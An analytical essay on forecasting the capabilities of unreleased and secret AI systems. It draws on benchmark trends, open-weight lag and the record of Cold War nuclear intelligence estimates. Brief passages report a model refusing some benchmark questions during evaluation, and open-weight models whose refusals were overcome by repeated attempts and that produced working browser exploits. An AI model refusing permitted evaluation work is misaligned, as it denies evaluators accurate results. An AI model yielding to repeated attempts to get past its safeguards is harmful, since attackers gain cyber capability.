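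The estimate of 1 April 2026 also shows how an accurate overall figure can miss a dangerous capability. That month Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partners in its Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix them, before any public release. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing in 2023. An assessor using the formula would have estimated general capability to within a point but would have had no warning of these jumps. The ECI combines many skills, so a large gain in one may barely change it. Forecasts of cyberattack need a trend based on cyber tests, though even that trend would have given too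 low an estimate in April.

Mythos Preview had visible effects outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model appeared. A similar surge could in principle reveal an unannounced model, but this one came two months after the announcement, and an attacker would keep the vulnerabilities secret instead of reporting them.

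In mathematics the formula fails for another reason. In the summer of 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Delaney and Acharya noted that it would stay unreleased for months, although GPT-5 had just come out. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. By then its public model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure how much better the next model is.

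### What testing misses

The estimate so far assumes that tests reveal everything a model can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, work out what happens when tests reveal only part of it.

The model places danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, with tests at different levels. A system fails every test above its true level. It may also fail tests below that level, because the tests are imperfect. The assessor's estimate is the highest level the system has demonstrated, so it can be too low but never too high.

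Let *k* be the sensitivity of the testing, meaning how thoroughly the tests cover each stretch of the scale. If *k* is the same everywhere, the chance of noticing that a system at true level *y* has crossed a threshold *T* is:

P(noticed) = 1 − e^(−k(y − T))

This is zero at the threshold and rises as the system moves beyond it. On average, the estimate is about 1/k below the true level, where k is the sensitivity. The gap is half a level when k is 2 and two levels when k is 0.5.

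Bova and colleagues put the threshold at level 5 and let the system improve by one level per time step. When testing detects a crossing, it does so half a step late on average if testing is strong and a step and a half late if it is weak. Missed crossings are a larger problem than these delays. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, falling to 0.1 where testing is sparse, reproduce the published results.

| Where the tests are | Threshold missed with strong testing (k = 2) | Threshold missed with weak testing (k = 0.5) |
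|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over the scale | Under 0.1% | 8% |
| Very few above level 6, threshold at level 5 | 9% | 41% |
| Very few above level 6, threshold well above that | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Weak testing spread evenly across capability levels does about as well as testing that is four times as strong but nearly stops one level past the threshold. A company that writes tests only for what its current model can almost do is therefore poorly prepared for a jump like the one in April 2026. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more dangerous abilities. They also expect competition to make companies spend less on new tests just as the old ones become too easy.

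The percentages are illustrative. According to the paper, its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and the sensitivity of any real set of tests is hard to work out. The paper's model also leaves out false alarms, which real tests can raise, for example if an AI system has seen the questions in training. Still, the paper gives a good reason to extend the range for an unreleased system upwards, because the outsider has not tested that system and the public score used as a starting point may itself be too low.

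### When the score depends on the set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory between steps.

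OpenAI advertised Astra's score of 99.9 rather than the 62.7 it got with the standard set-up. MindStudio, an AI software company, accepts that the set-up behind the higher score may be closer to how people use the product, but objects that OpenAI's chart compared the result with older models that had worked under less favourable conditions. A forecaster needs the 62.7 to measure how fast AI is improving, because other models took the test in the same way. The 99.9 is better evidence of what Astra can do for its owner, who will use whatever set-up works best. An assessor who had seen only the standard result would have thought that Astra failed more than a third of the test.

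METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had a similar difficulty in June 2026. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they were not robust. A forecaster who quotes only one makes the measurement look much more certain than it was.

Safeguards can lower a score too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions when evaluators used it through Anthropic's programming interface. Evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One evaluator, Artificial Analysis, recorded that the older model was used on roughly 8 per cent of its tasks. Anthropic's staff may be able to switch such safeguards off, so the public score may understate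 what they can get from the model. Outsiders could not independently test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

High scores can also mislead. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. An estimated ECI score of 170 for an unreleased model is thus a forecast of its test results, and the forecaster still has to argue that a model with those results could carry out an attack or run a research project.

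### Trends, crowds and developers

A trend line takes little effort to draw, is public, and is hard for anyone to skew in their own favor, but it predicts badly when the rate of progress changes. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, though it warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Extending that line from GPT-4 Turbo, the best public model at the time, would have predicted a score of about 144 for April 2026, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7.

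Expert panels and prediction markets can allow for things a trend line leaves out, such as a chip shortage or a new training method. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 62 per cent chance to a score of 170 or more, with 170 to 175 the most likely range. Extending the trend from the best score that month gives 170 at the end of the year, so the traders expected a slightly higher score than the trend implies. But they could see the trend too, so a forecaster who treats their agreement with it as separate evidence is probably counting the trend twice. The market may also be hard to settle, because Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind the index in November.

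Only the developer has observed the unreleased system. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, records that Anthropic used internal as well as public benchmarks to place Mythos Preview on a scale of the same kind. A developer can also choose which results to publish, and OpenAI's use of the 99.9 per cent figure shows how much that choice can matter. Statements that others can check deserve the most trust. Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview was specific, and AISI's tests and the rise in disclosures later supported it. A claim that it was "the most intelligent model in the world" would have been much weaker evidence because it is harder to check.

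Forecasts of general capability over the next few months should rely mostly on the trend. For a particular skill, a developer's specific claim should count for more than the trend, especially if the developer has let outsiders test the model. Panels are more useful for later dates, when the main uncertainty is whether the trend will continue.

### What ambition adds once the tests are in

Suppose two companies have each built a model, and a forecaster wants to know whether either model can break into a defended network. One company has said it wants a system that can do this, so the forecaster gives its model a 40 per cent chance of being capable. The other company sells a programming assistant, and the forecaster gives its model a 20 per cent chance. Both models then take a test that 90 per cent of capable systems and only 5 per cent of others pass.

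If both models pass the test, the probabilities rise to 92 and 82 per cent. If both fail, the probabilities drop to 7 and 3 per cent. The ambition made a difference of twenty points before the test, but only ten after a pass and four after a fail. With a better test, the remaining difference would be almost zero. A company's ambition affects what its model can do only through the work the company has put into the model, and the test measures the result of that work directly.

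A company's ambitions still matter for systems that nobody outside it has tested, because they may affect the delay before release. Delaney and Acharya argue that a company with a model able to speed up AI research has a strong reason to keep it from competitors. If so, a company that aims to automate AI research, as OpenAI does, may hold back its best models for longer than one that only wants to sell software. Raising the assumed delay from four months to eight adds another five points to the estimate. The argument is plausible but has little evidence so far, and the need for revenue gives companies a reason to release sooner. A forecaster should therefore raise the top of the range before moving the central estimate.

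### Open-weight models and secret state systems

A state's secret system has no release date to count back from. The nearest public evidence is how far *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading companies' closed models. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so this lag also gives some indication of how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

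In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. The two figures do not match, because 8 points is more than six months of progress at the usual rate. The method probably explains the difference. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* uses the latest date on which the best closed model was "not significantly better" than the open one, so an open model can count as level with a closed model that scores a little higher.

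The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the measure. The first figure below comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of many tests.

| How to measure the lag of GLM-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| First closed model to reach its Artificial Analysis score | 3.4 months |
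| Closed models that match it on AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| Closed model that matches it on AISI's simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| First closed model to exceed its ECI score | 7 months |
| ECI points behind the best closed model, at 14 points a year | 9 months |

The last figure is larger because it measures the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed model of the day, whereas the others measure how long ago a closed model was as good as GLM-5.2. Defenders need the gap to assess today's strongest attacker, and the time lag to estimate when today's best abilities will be available to everyone.

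AISI found that open models' lag on cyber tasks had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025. It cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the next leading open model, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

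These figures allow a rough estimate for a secret Chinese system. By mid-August 2026, the best Chinese model in the ECI data was Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 points in July. Adding the gains expected over four months of delay and the month since its release gives about 163. That is roughly level with Claude Fable 5, the best American model then public, and six or seven points below the estimate for the best unreleased system anywhere. A Chinese model a year ahead of anything China had published would score about 171. That isn't impossible, but a Chinese laboratory would have had to beat every public American model by nearly nine points with far less computing power.

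The estimate uses a four-month release delay taken from American companies, but Chinese companies may well release their models sooner. The lag also changes over time. SemiAnalysis argues that it grows when one laboratory finds a new method and shrinks as the others work out how to copy it. A secret programme might have fewer chips than Kimi's developer, or it might pool the chips of several companies. It might also steal an American model, as Delaney and Acharya fear, which would eliminate its lag immediately.

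The lag is more reliable as a lower limit. Any state with enough chips to run the best open-weight model has that model's abilities, whether or not it has a programme of its own, and so does an armed group that can rent the computing power. Those abilities are considerable. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before they reached users. AISI found that safeguards in the open models it tested offered little resistance, and that repeated attempts overcame the occasional refusal.

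There is no comparable upper limit. AISI's results apply only to cyber capabilities, and it warns against drawing conclusions from them about others. Even within cyber, a state could train a specialised system on vulnerabilities that only its own intelligence service knows about. Such a system might get mediocre scores on every public benchmark and still be very good at breaking into the networks it was built to attack.

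## Whether assessors more often over-read or under-read

A secret system may be much better than public scores suggest. Raising every estimate to be safe would make sense if assessors had usually guessed too low in the past. The longest record of past assessments is for nuclear weapons, but two scholars who studied it seem to have reached opposite conclusions.

Alex Bollfrass compared how American, British, West German and East German intelligence agencies tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In a 2018 article for the politics website Good Authority, he reported that since the 1960s intelligence agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they overestimated it. In a chapter of *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty, 2020), Jonas Schneider found that American agencies usually overestimated how many countries would get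 the bomb.

### What the nuclear studies counted

Schneider used twelve declassified American surveys of the spread of nuclear weapons, written between 1957 and 1991. Most looked ten years ahead. He kept only predictions that could turn out to be wrong, so he counted a statement that a country "will" or "is likely to" build a bomb, but not that it "could". He then gave each survey one overall verdict by comparing the number of states it expected to seek or acquire nuclear weapons with the number that did. Eight surveys predicted far too many and three slightly too few. The other had no net error, though it was wrong about some countries.

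Bollfrass mainly studied how well agencies knew what a programme was doing and how far it had got. By his calculation, American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, so the ten-to-one ratio applies only to the small share that were wrong. If a tenth of all estimates were wrong, about 9 per cent of the total would be too low and 1 per cent too high.

An agency can easily make both kinds of error at once. Suppose it predicts that eight countries will start weapons programmes but only four do, and it believes each of those four is two years further from a bomb than it really is. Schneider's method would record one overestimate, while counting the errors about each country's progress would give four underestimates.

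The difference between predicting new programmes and tracking known ones therefore explains part of the disagreement. The years covered explain some of the rest, because Bollfrass's ratio leaves out the 1950s. Miller (2021) scored 199 judgements about individual countries in the seven surveys from 1957 to 1966 and found close to 80 per cent correct. His *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* gives figures from which we can work out how many of the errors were over-readings and how many were under-readings.

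| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements where proliferation did occur | 18 | 56 |
| Analysts had predicted it | 14 (78%) | 43 (77%) |
| Judgements where it did not occur | 25 | 100 |
| Analysts had predicted it anyway | 18 (72%) | 8 (8%) |

The analysts recognised just over three-quarters of the real cases in both periods, but their false alarm rate fell from 72 per cent in the late 1950s to 8 per cent in the 1960s. A prediction of proliferation had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in the first period, which made it almost worthless as evidence, and nearly ten in the second. Most errors in the first period were false alarms (18, against 4 misses), but in the second, misses were more common (13, against 8 false alarms). These counts are less reliable than they look because the surveys repeatedly assessed the same countries, and West Germany and Japan alone account for 40 of the 199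 judgements.

Miller thinks the analysts improved because they learned from their early failures. He also considered new spy satellites as an explanation, but these mostly photographed other countries. Schneider points to better access. In 1958 the State Department asked its embassies to report more on the politics of nuclear decisions, and most of the countries were allies with many American officials and soldiers. From the 1970s the agencies worried more about developing countries they understood less well, and Schneider finds that they went back to predicting too much.

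Miller scored the 1974 survey 89 per cent correct, which seems to contradict this, but both scholars can be right. Suppose a survey of 27 countries predicts that five will get the bomb, but only two of those five do, and no other country does. The survey is right about 24 of the 27, or 89 per cent, but it predicted more than twice as many new nuclear powers as there were. A survey can get most countries right simply because most never try to get the bomb.

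In an unpublished paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), Montgomery and Mount studied American estimates of 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted to build nuclear weapons. Like Bollfrass, they looked at the progress of real programmes, but they found that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates, mainly for policy reasons. According to Schneider, the version they published in 2014 also found that overestimation was the rule.

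The difference between known and new programmes does not fully explain why Montgomery and Mount disagree with Bollfrass. They disagree even about how often the agencies were right, so the two studies must have used very different samples or standards of correctness. A forecaster should not treat the ten-to-one ratio as a general rule.

Some of the agencies' warnings, like Kennedy's fears, may look exaggerated because they prompted action that prevented the outcome. Schneider says his results hold after he controls for this effect. That is hard to do, since nobody knows what Taiwan, for example, would have done if Washington had not pressed it to abandon its nuclear weapons work.

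### Filling in an unknown intention

Schneider argues that analysts overestimated because they knew more about what countries could build than about what their leaders wanted, and inferred intentions from capabilities. In 1974 they had "no reliable information" about Taiwan's nuclear plans but still wrote that it would probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s. In 1982 they judged that Argentina was building a facility whose only practical use was making nuclear explosives, but Argentina never tried to make any. The National Intelligence Council, which approves such surveys, reviewed the errors in 1985 and blamed "straight-line projections" from the pace at which countries were acquiring technology.

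Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* looks more closely at two countries whose aims were hard to read. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, called the test peaceful, and decided to build an arsenal only in 1989. Argentina rejected the main nuclear treaties and built a secret enrichment plant, but it probably never intended to build a bomb. Bollfrass compared what American, British and West German intelligence told their governments about both countries from the 1960s to the 1980s.

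Clear overestimates were a minority. Some of those about India came from expecting it to answer a rival's bomb with its own. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, American agencies gave better than even odds that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought India could have about a dozen by 1970, but an arsenal did not appear for another two decades. Bollfrass found no such effect for Argentina, whose competition with Brazil was mostly about prestige.

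The same expectation could also make an estimate too low. In 1969 British analysts thought India was unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years unless it had reason to expect large-scale hostilities with China. No Chinese attack came, but India exploded its device less than five years later. The analysts had focused so much on the Chinese threat that they gave too little weight to India's other reasons for a test.

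More information about intentions did not reliably improve the estimates. India, an open democracy, produced a great deal of it, yet the American agencies failed to foresee its 1974 test. When they reviewed that failure, they found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports that pointed towards a test. Access did help assessors understand equipment, but knowing what a reactor can produce does not establish what a government will decide to do with it. West Germany, which sold Argentina its first power reactor, understood the country's nuclear industry well, although its intelligence service had much less reach than the American one.

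Treaties gave mixed evidence too. Analysts were right to keep watching India after it refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina's refusal looked equally suspicious, but came mostly from a nationalist dislike of foreign control. Analysts also put too much trust in the agreements India had signed, and wrongly assumed it would not use a reactor supplied by Canada to make material for an explosion.

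Bollfrass chose the two countries because their aims were ambiguous, so his results may not apply to simpler cases. But they suggest that an assessor who expects every rival to join a race will sometimes see a programme too early and sometimes miss one that has another motive.

### Iraq before 1991 and the Soviet biological programme

As Friedman (2013) pointed out, inquiries into prominent failures cannot show how accurate intelligence is in general. They can still show how a particular kind of mistake happens. In the famous underestimates, the assessors usually knew or suspected that there was a programme but misjudged its size or speed.

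The Soviet atomic bomb came about four years before the date American agencies thought most likely. General Groves expected the Russians to take 20 years, and President Truman thought they would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

Iraq's interest in a bomb was well known in the 1980s. Israel had bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building one, and Western governments knew that Iraq was shopping abroad for enrichment equipment. After the attack, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. One of its methods used calutrons, machines with enormous electromagnets, which the Manhattan Project had used for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had abandoned them as slow and wasteful and made much of the design public. Few Western analysts expected anyone to choose such an old technique, although it suited a country that had plenty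 of money but could not easily buy anything better.

When the air war began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later identified more than twenty. Analysts missed so many partly because they assumed Iraq would choose the method they would have chosen, an error known as mirror imaging. Because the agencies remembered missing so much in 1991, they were readier to believe in hidden weapons in 2002.

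The Soviet biological programme was harder to assess because its stated ambition was the reverse of its real one. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then expanded its work on them behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which also made vaccines and other medical products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible. President Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

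Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. It employed tens of thousands of people. For ten years the United States had rightly suspected that the programme existed but had greatly underestimated its size. More photographs would not have helped much, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks a lot like one that grows them for weapons.

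### DeepSeek before and after January 2025

Americans went from under-reading DeepSeek to over-reading it within weeks. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. That month DeepSeek released V2, a model so cheap to use that it started a price war among Chinese companies. A few specialists in Chinese technology wrote about the company, but most investors and politicians had never heard of it.

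DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On several math and programming tests, R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later, Nvidia lost about 590 billion dollars in market value in a single day, as investors worried that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought.

Much of the alarm was about many reports that DeepSeek's model had cost 5.6 million dollars to build. DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model underneath R1, had explained that this figure covered only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips, and left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the company had spent well over 500 million dollars on hardware. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was roughly in line with how fast costs were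 already falling. Amodei had reasons to play down the achievement, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he supports export controls, but DeepSeek's own paper supports his point about the headline cost.

Both the surprise and the later alarm came from overlooking what DeepSeek had published. Someone who had tested V2 and V3 as they were released would have known by December that the gap was well under two years, and would have had no reason in January to conclude that a Chinese company could now build a leading model for a few million dollars.

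### Forecasts of AI progress

Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI test scores. In August 2021 a group of professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, to reach about 13 per cent by June 2022. A Google model scored 50 per cent that month.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger forecasting tournament with AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four AI results that the institute later checked, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10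 per cent, and the specialists about 25 per cent.

Four results from one fast-moving field are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all of them. But the forecast errors were large and in the same direction.

Predictions of practical usefulness, by contrast, have been too high. In early 2025 METR, a testing organisation, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by nearly 40 per cent, but the programmers took 19 per cent longer with them. METR has since judged that newer tools probably help more, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps programmers now. But it shows that experts who underestimate a model's test scores may still overestimate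 how useful a model with those scores is in practice, and forecasting a dangerous capability requires estimating both.

### Overconfidence among officials

A forecaster can also be too sure of a conclusion without leaning consistently towards alarm or calm. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured this in 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at NATO's own defence college and three others, in Canada, Norway and the United States. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true, which produced 63,130 estimates in total.

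Statements the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true about 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored them by the average squared difference between each estimate and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. The average official scored 0.280, and about two-thirds did worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by answering 50 per cent to everything. Statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit. Being less certain every time would have improved the scores of 96 per cent of them.

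The officials were also too ready to believe whatever a question suggested. Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such questions, the average total was 110 per cent, and 244 of the totals were above 100. A forecaster who is asked only "Does this state have a secret AI programme?" will probably give too high a number for the same reason.

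Friedman gave a random group of officials a short description of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took about two minutes to read. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is an improvement, but it's still worse than they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time.

The study measures quick survey answers that the officials did not have to defend to colleagues. Most of the questions were about present facts, although the officials were even more overconfident when they made forecasts. The size of the gap also depends on the questions, because people generally look more overconfident on hard ones. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident. It would therefore be a mistake to lower every published 90 per cent to 57.

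### What a forecaster can carry over to AI

The nuclear record can help a reader guess which error a particular argument about AI is likely to contain, but it does not justify adjusting every forecast by a fixed amount. A reader who had learned to ignore American predictions of proliferation in 1958 would have ignored much better ones in the 1960s. If a forecaster infers a secret programme from a state's chips and engineers, with little evidence of what its leaders have decided, the forecast is probably too high, as nuclear forecasts were for Taiwan. If the programme is known and the question is how big or advanced it is, Iraq and the Soviet Union are reasons to raise the top of the range, though Montgomery and Mount's results are a reason not to move the central estimate far.

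AI has its own forecasting record for test scores. A panel forecast well below the current trend probably repeats the old mistake of forecasting too low, so the forecaster should raise it to the trend. There is no good case for going higher, because the release-delay estimates for the Epoch index since early 2025 missed by two points at most, and some were too high.

Overconfidence is the best candidate for a general correction, provided the forecaster moves her estimate towards the base rate. Friedman advises treating "likely" as closer to 60 per cent than to 90, and "unlikely" as closer to 40 than to 10. That suits statements that are about as likely to be true as false, but secret AI programmes are much rarer. Suppose the base rate is 10 per cent, and a forecaster has lowered her estimate to 2 per cent after a thorough search found nothing. Moving halfway towards 50 would raise it to 26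 per cent, more than double the base rate, even though the search gave her evidence against a programme.

A forecaster who suspects that she has overrated the evidence should move her estimate back towards the base rate. Suppose other evidence had raised her estimate from a base rate of 10 per cent to 80 per cent, which takes a likelihood ratio of 36. She might use the square root of that ratio, 6, which gives 40 per cent. The square root is only a convenient choice, and a forecaster with a scored record should use that record to decide how far to move.

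She can correct more simply for the effect of the question's wording by asking one group of colleagues for the chance that a state has a secret programme, and a similar group for the chance that it has none. If the groups answer 60 and 50 per cent, scaling the answers to add up to 100 per cent gives about 55 per cent for a programme.

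## When an uncertain inference justifies action

The right response to a state's suspected secret AI programme depends on both how likely the evidence makes it that the programme exists and how much harm each possible mistake would do. People insure their houses against fires they think very unlikely, yet leave home without an umbrella when there is a 10 per cent chance of rain.

Assessors who raise their probability estimates because the potential harm is serious can count the same caution twice. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that a programme exists but reports 10 per cent to be safe. Her minister has already decided to act on anything above 5 per cent because of the damage a programme could do. He acts on her report, although neither of them would have chosen to act if she had reported 3 per cent.

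### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the programme exists. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a programme that does not exist, and *M* the loss avoided by acting on one that does, after paying for the response. Acting gains M with probability p and loses F with probability 1 − p, so on average it is better than doing nothing if:

pM > (1 − p)F

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(F + M) > F. A government should therefore act when:

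p > F/(F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 19, the threshold is 5 per cent. If M is only 4, it is 20 per cent.

The table shows the average gain from acting, in units of F, after each of the two searches that found nothing. The probability of a programme was 8 per cent after the thorough search and 26 per cent after the poor one.

| Probability after the search | M = 19, threshold 5% | M = 4, threshold 20% |
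|---|---|---|
| 8% | Act: gain of 0.60 | Do not act: loss of 0.60 |
| 26% | Act: gain of 4.20 | Act: gain of 0.30 |

When M is 19, the government should act after either search, even though the thorough search was good evidence against a programme. When M is 4, it should act only after the poor search. Two ministers who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about what to do if they use different values of M.

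M measures what the response would achieve, which may be much less than the harm the programme could do, so supporters of a response can easily exaggerate M by citing the full harm. Suppose a foreign cyberattack system could cause damage of 100, but the proposed response would prevent only 5 of that and would cost 1. M is then 5 − 1 = 4.

A forecaster who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 2 or 14 per cent should use 8 per cent for a decision that has to be made today. Her uncertainty about the probability is not an extra reason to act, though it may be a good reason to find out more first.

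### From "likely" to "could"

In 1995, American intelligence agencies judged that over the next fifteen years no country outside the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Many Republicans in Congress thought this complacent, and Congress created a commission to review the assessment. Donald Rumsfeld, who was secretary of defence in the 1970s and again from 2001, chaired it.

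The Rumsfeld Commission reported in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran would each be able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within about ten. It warned that the U.S. government might not know about the decision for several of those years.

The agencies had estimated what was likely, while the commission described what a country could do once it had decided to build such a missile. Suppose a country that has decided to build one has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding within five years. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it has decided, the chance that it will have a missile within five years is 6 per cent. If there is a 70 per cent chance that it has decided, the figure is 42 per cent. In both cases the country "could" have a missile in five years, but a government whose threshold for acting is 20 per cent should act only in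 the second.

The commission's point about warning was stronger. Suppose a missile takes five years to build, a defence against it takes eight, and the first three years of work on the missile leave no trace. A government that waits for evidence of the missile before starting on a defence will be undefended for six years. Because a late response avoids less of the loss, the government has good reason to start when the probability of a missile is lower, but this isn't evidence that any country has decided to build one.

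On 31 August 1998 North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan, which made the commission look prescient. In their 1999 estimate the agencies gave much more prominence to what countries could do. They also counted missiles that could reach only Alaska or Hawaii, and treated the threat as starting with a first successful test instead of with deployment. Some analysts objected that the emphasis on "could" made implausible developments seem credible.

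The 1995 judgement was correct as stated, since no new country had a missile able to reach the 48 states by 2010. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, and Iran had still not tested one twenty years after the commission reported. The commission's five-year estimate started from a country's decision to develop such a missile, so Iran's record doesn't refute it if Iran never made that decision. But if North Korea had already decided by 1998, as its launch suggests, five years was far too short.

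### Worst-case estimates as insurance

From the start of the Cold War, American analysts estimated the worst an enemy could do. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, recalls that nobody directly asked whether policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to policymakers, but analysts sometimes made it for them by leaning towards the most plausible worst case. They reasoned that an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance".

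This is an argument about F and M, but the analysts built it into their estimates of Soviet forces, where readers could not see it. From 1955 to 1957 they projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers. Estimates from 1946 to 1952 examined what the Soviets could do in an attack one and a half to two years ahead, and the date of that attack kept moving later as the years passed.

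Caution also distorted how some analysts read new evidence. When Soviet missile tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems. Air Force intelligence concluded that it worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it quickly. By 1961 the agencies recognised that the pause had been due to problems with the missile.

Leaning towards the worst case did not even prevent underestimates. The agencies underestimated the number of Soviet soldiers in the early 1950s and the number of medium bombers from 1954 to 1957. An analyst can exaggerate every threat she has thought of and still be unprepared for others.

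Garthoff's main objection is that the analysts treated Soviet intentions and forces as fixed. They almost never considered that Soviet leaders might be reacting to American policy, including American responses to the estimates. Unlike buying too much fire insurance, arming against a weapons programme that doesn't exist may increase the danger by giving the rival country a reason to start one.

### What precaution costs

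The case for acting early is still serious. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, warns that outsiders may recognise AI advances late and that progress could remain exponential. For example, the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level model fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If the United States held back and China pulled ahead, Washington might have to spend more on catching up than it had saved, or accept Chinese dominance. Where the effects of a delay can't be reversed, M is large and the threshold should be low.

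But a precaution also uses resources that could have gone elsewhere, and F should include the resulting losses. Webster thinks an all-out American effort to reach AGI could mean cutting back or scrapping the next generation of fighter aircraft or attack submarines. If AGI failed to arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its lead in industry.

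False alarms also damage credibility. A government that acts whenever the probability exceeds 5 per cent will often be wrong, and for threats at the threshold it will be wrong nineteen times in twenty. That can be a sensible policy, but the public will see the mistakes, especially if officials described each threat as certain. In August 2013 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons near Damascus. Parliament nevertheless voted against military action, and the prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. The false alarm of 2002 thus contributed to a weaker response to a real attack eleven years later.

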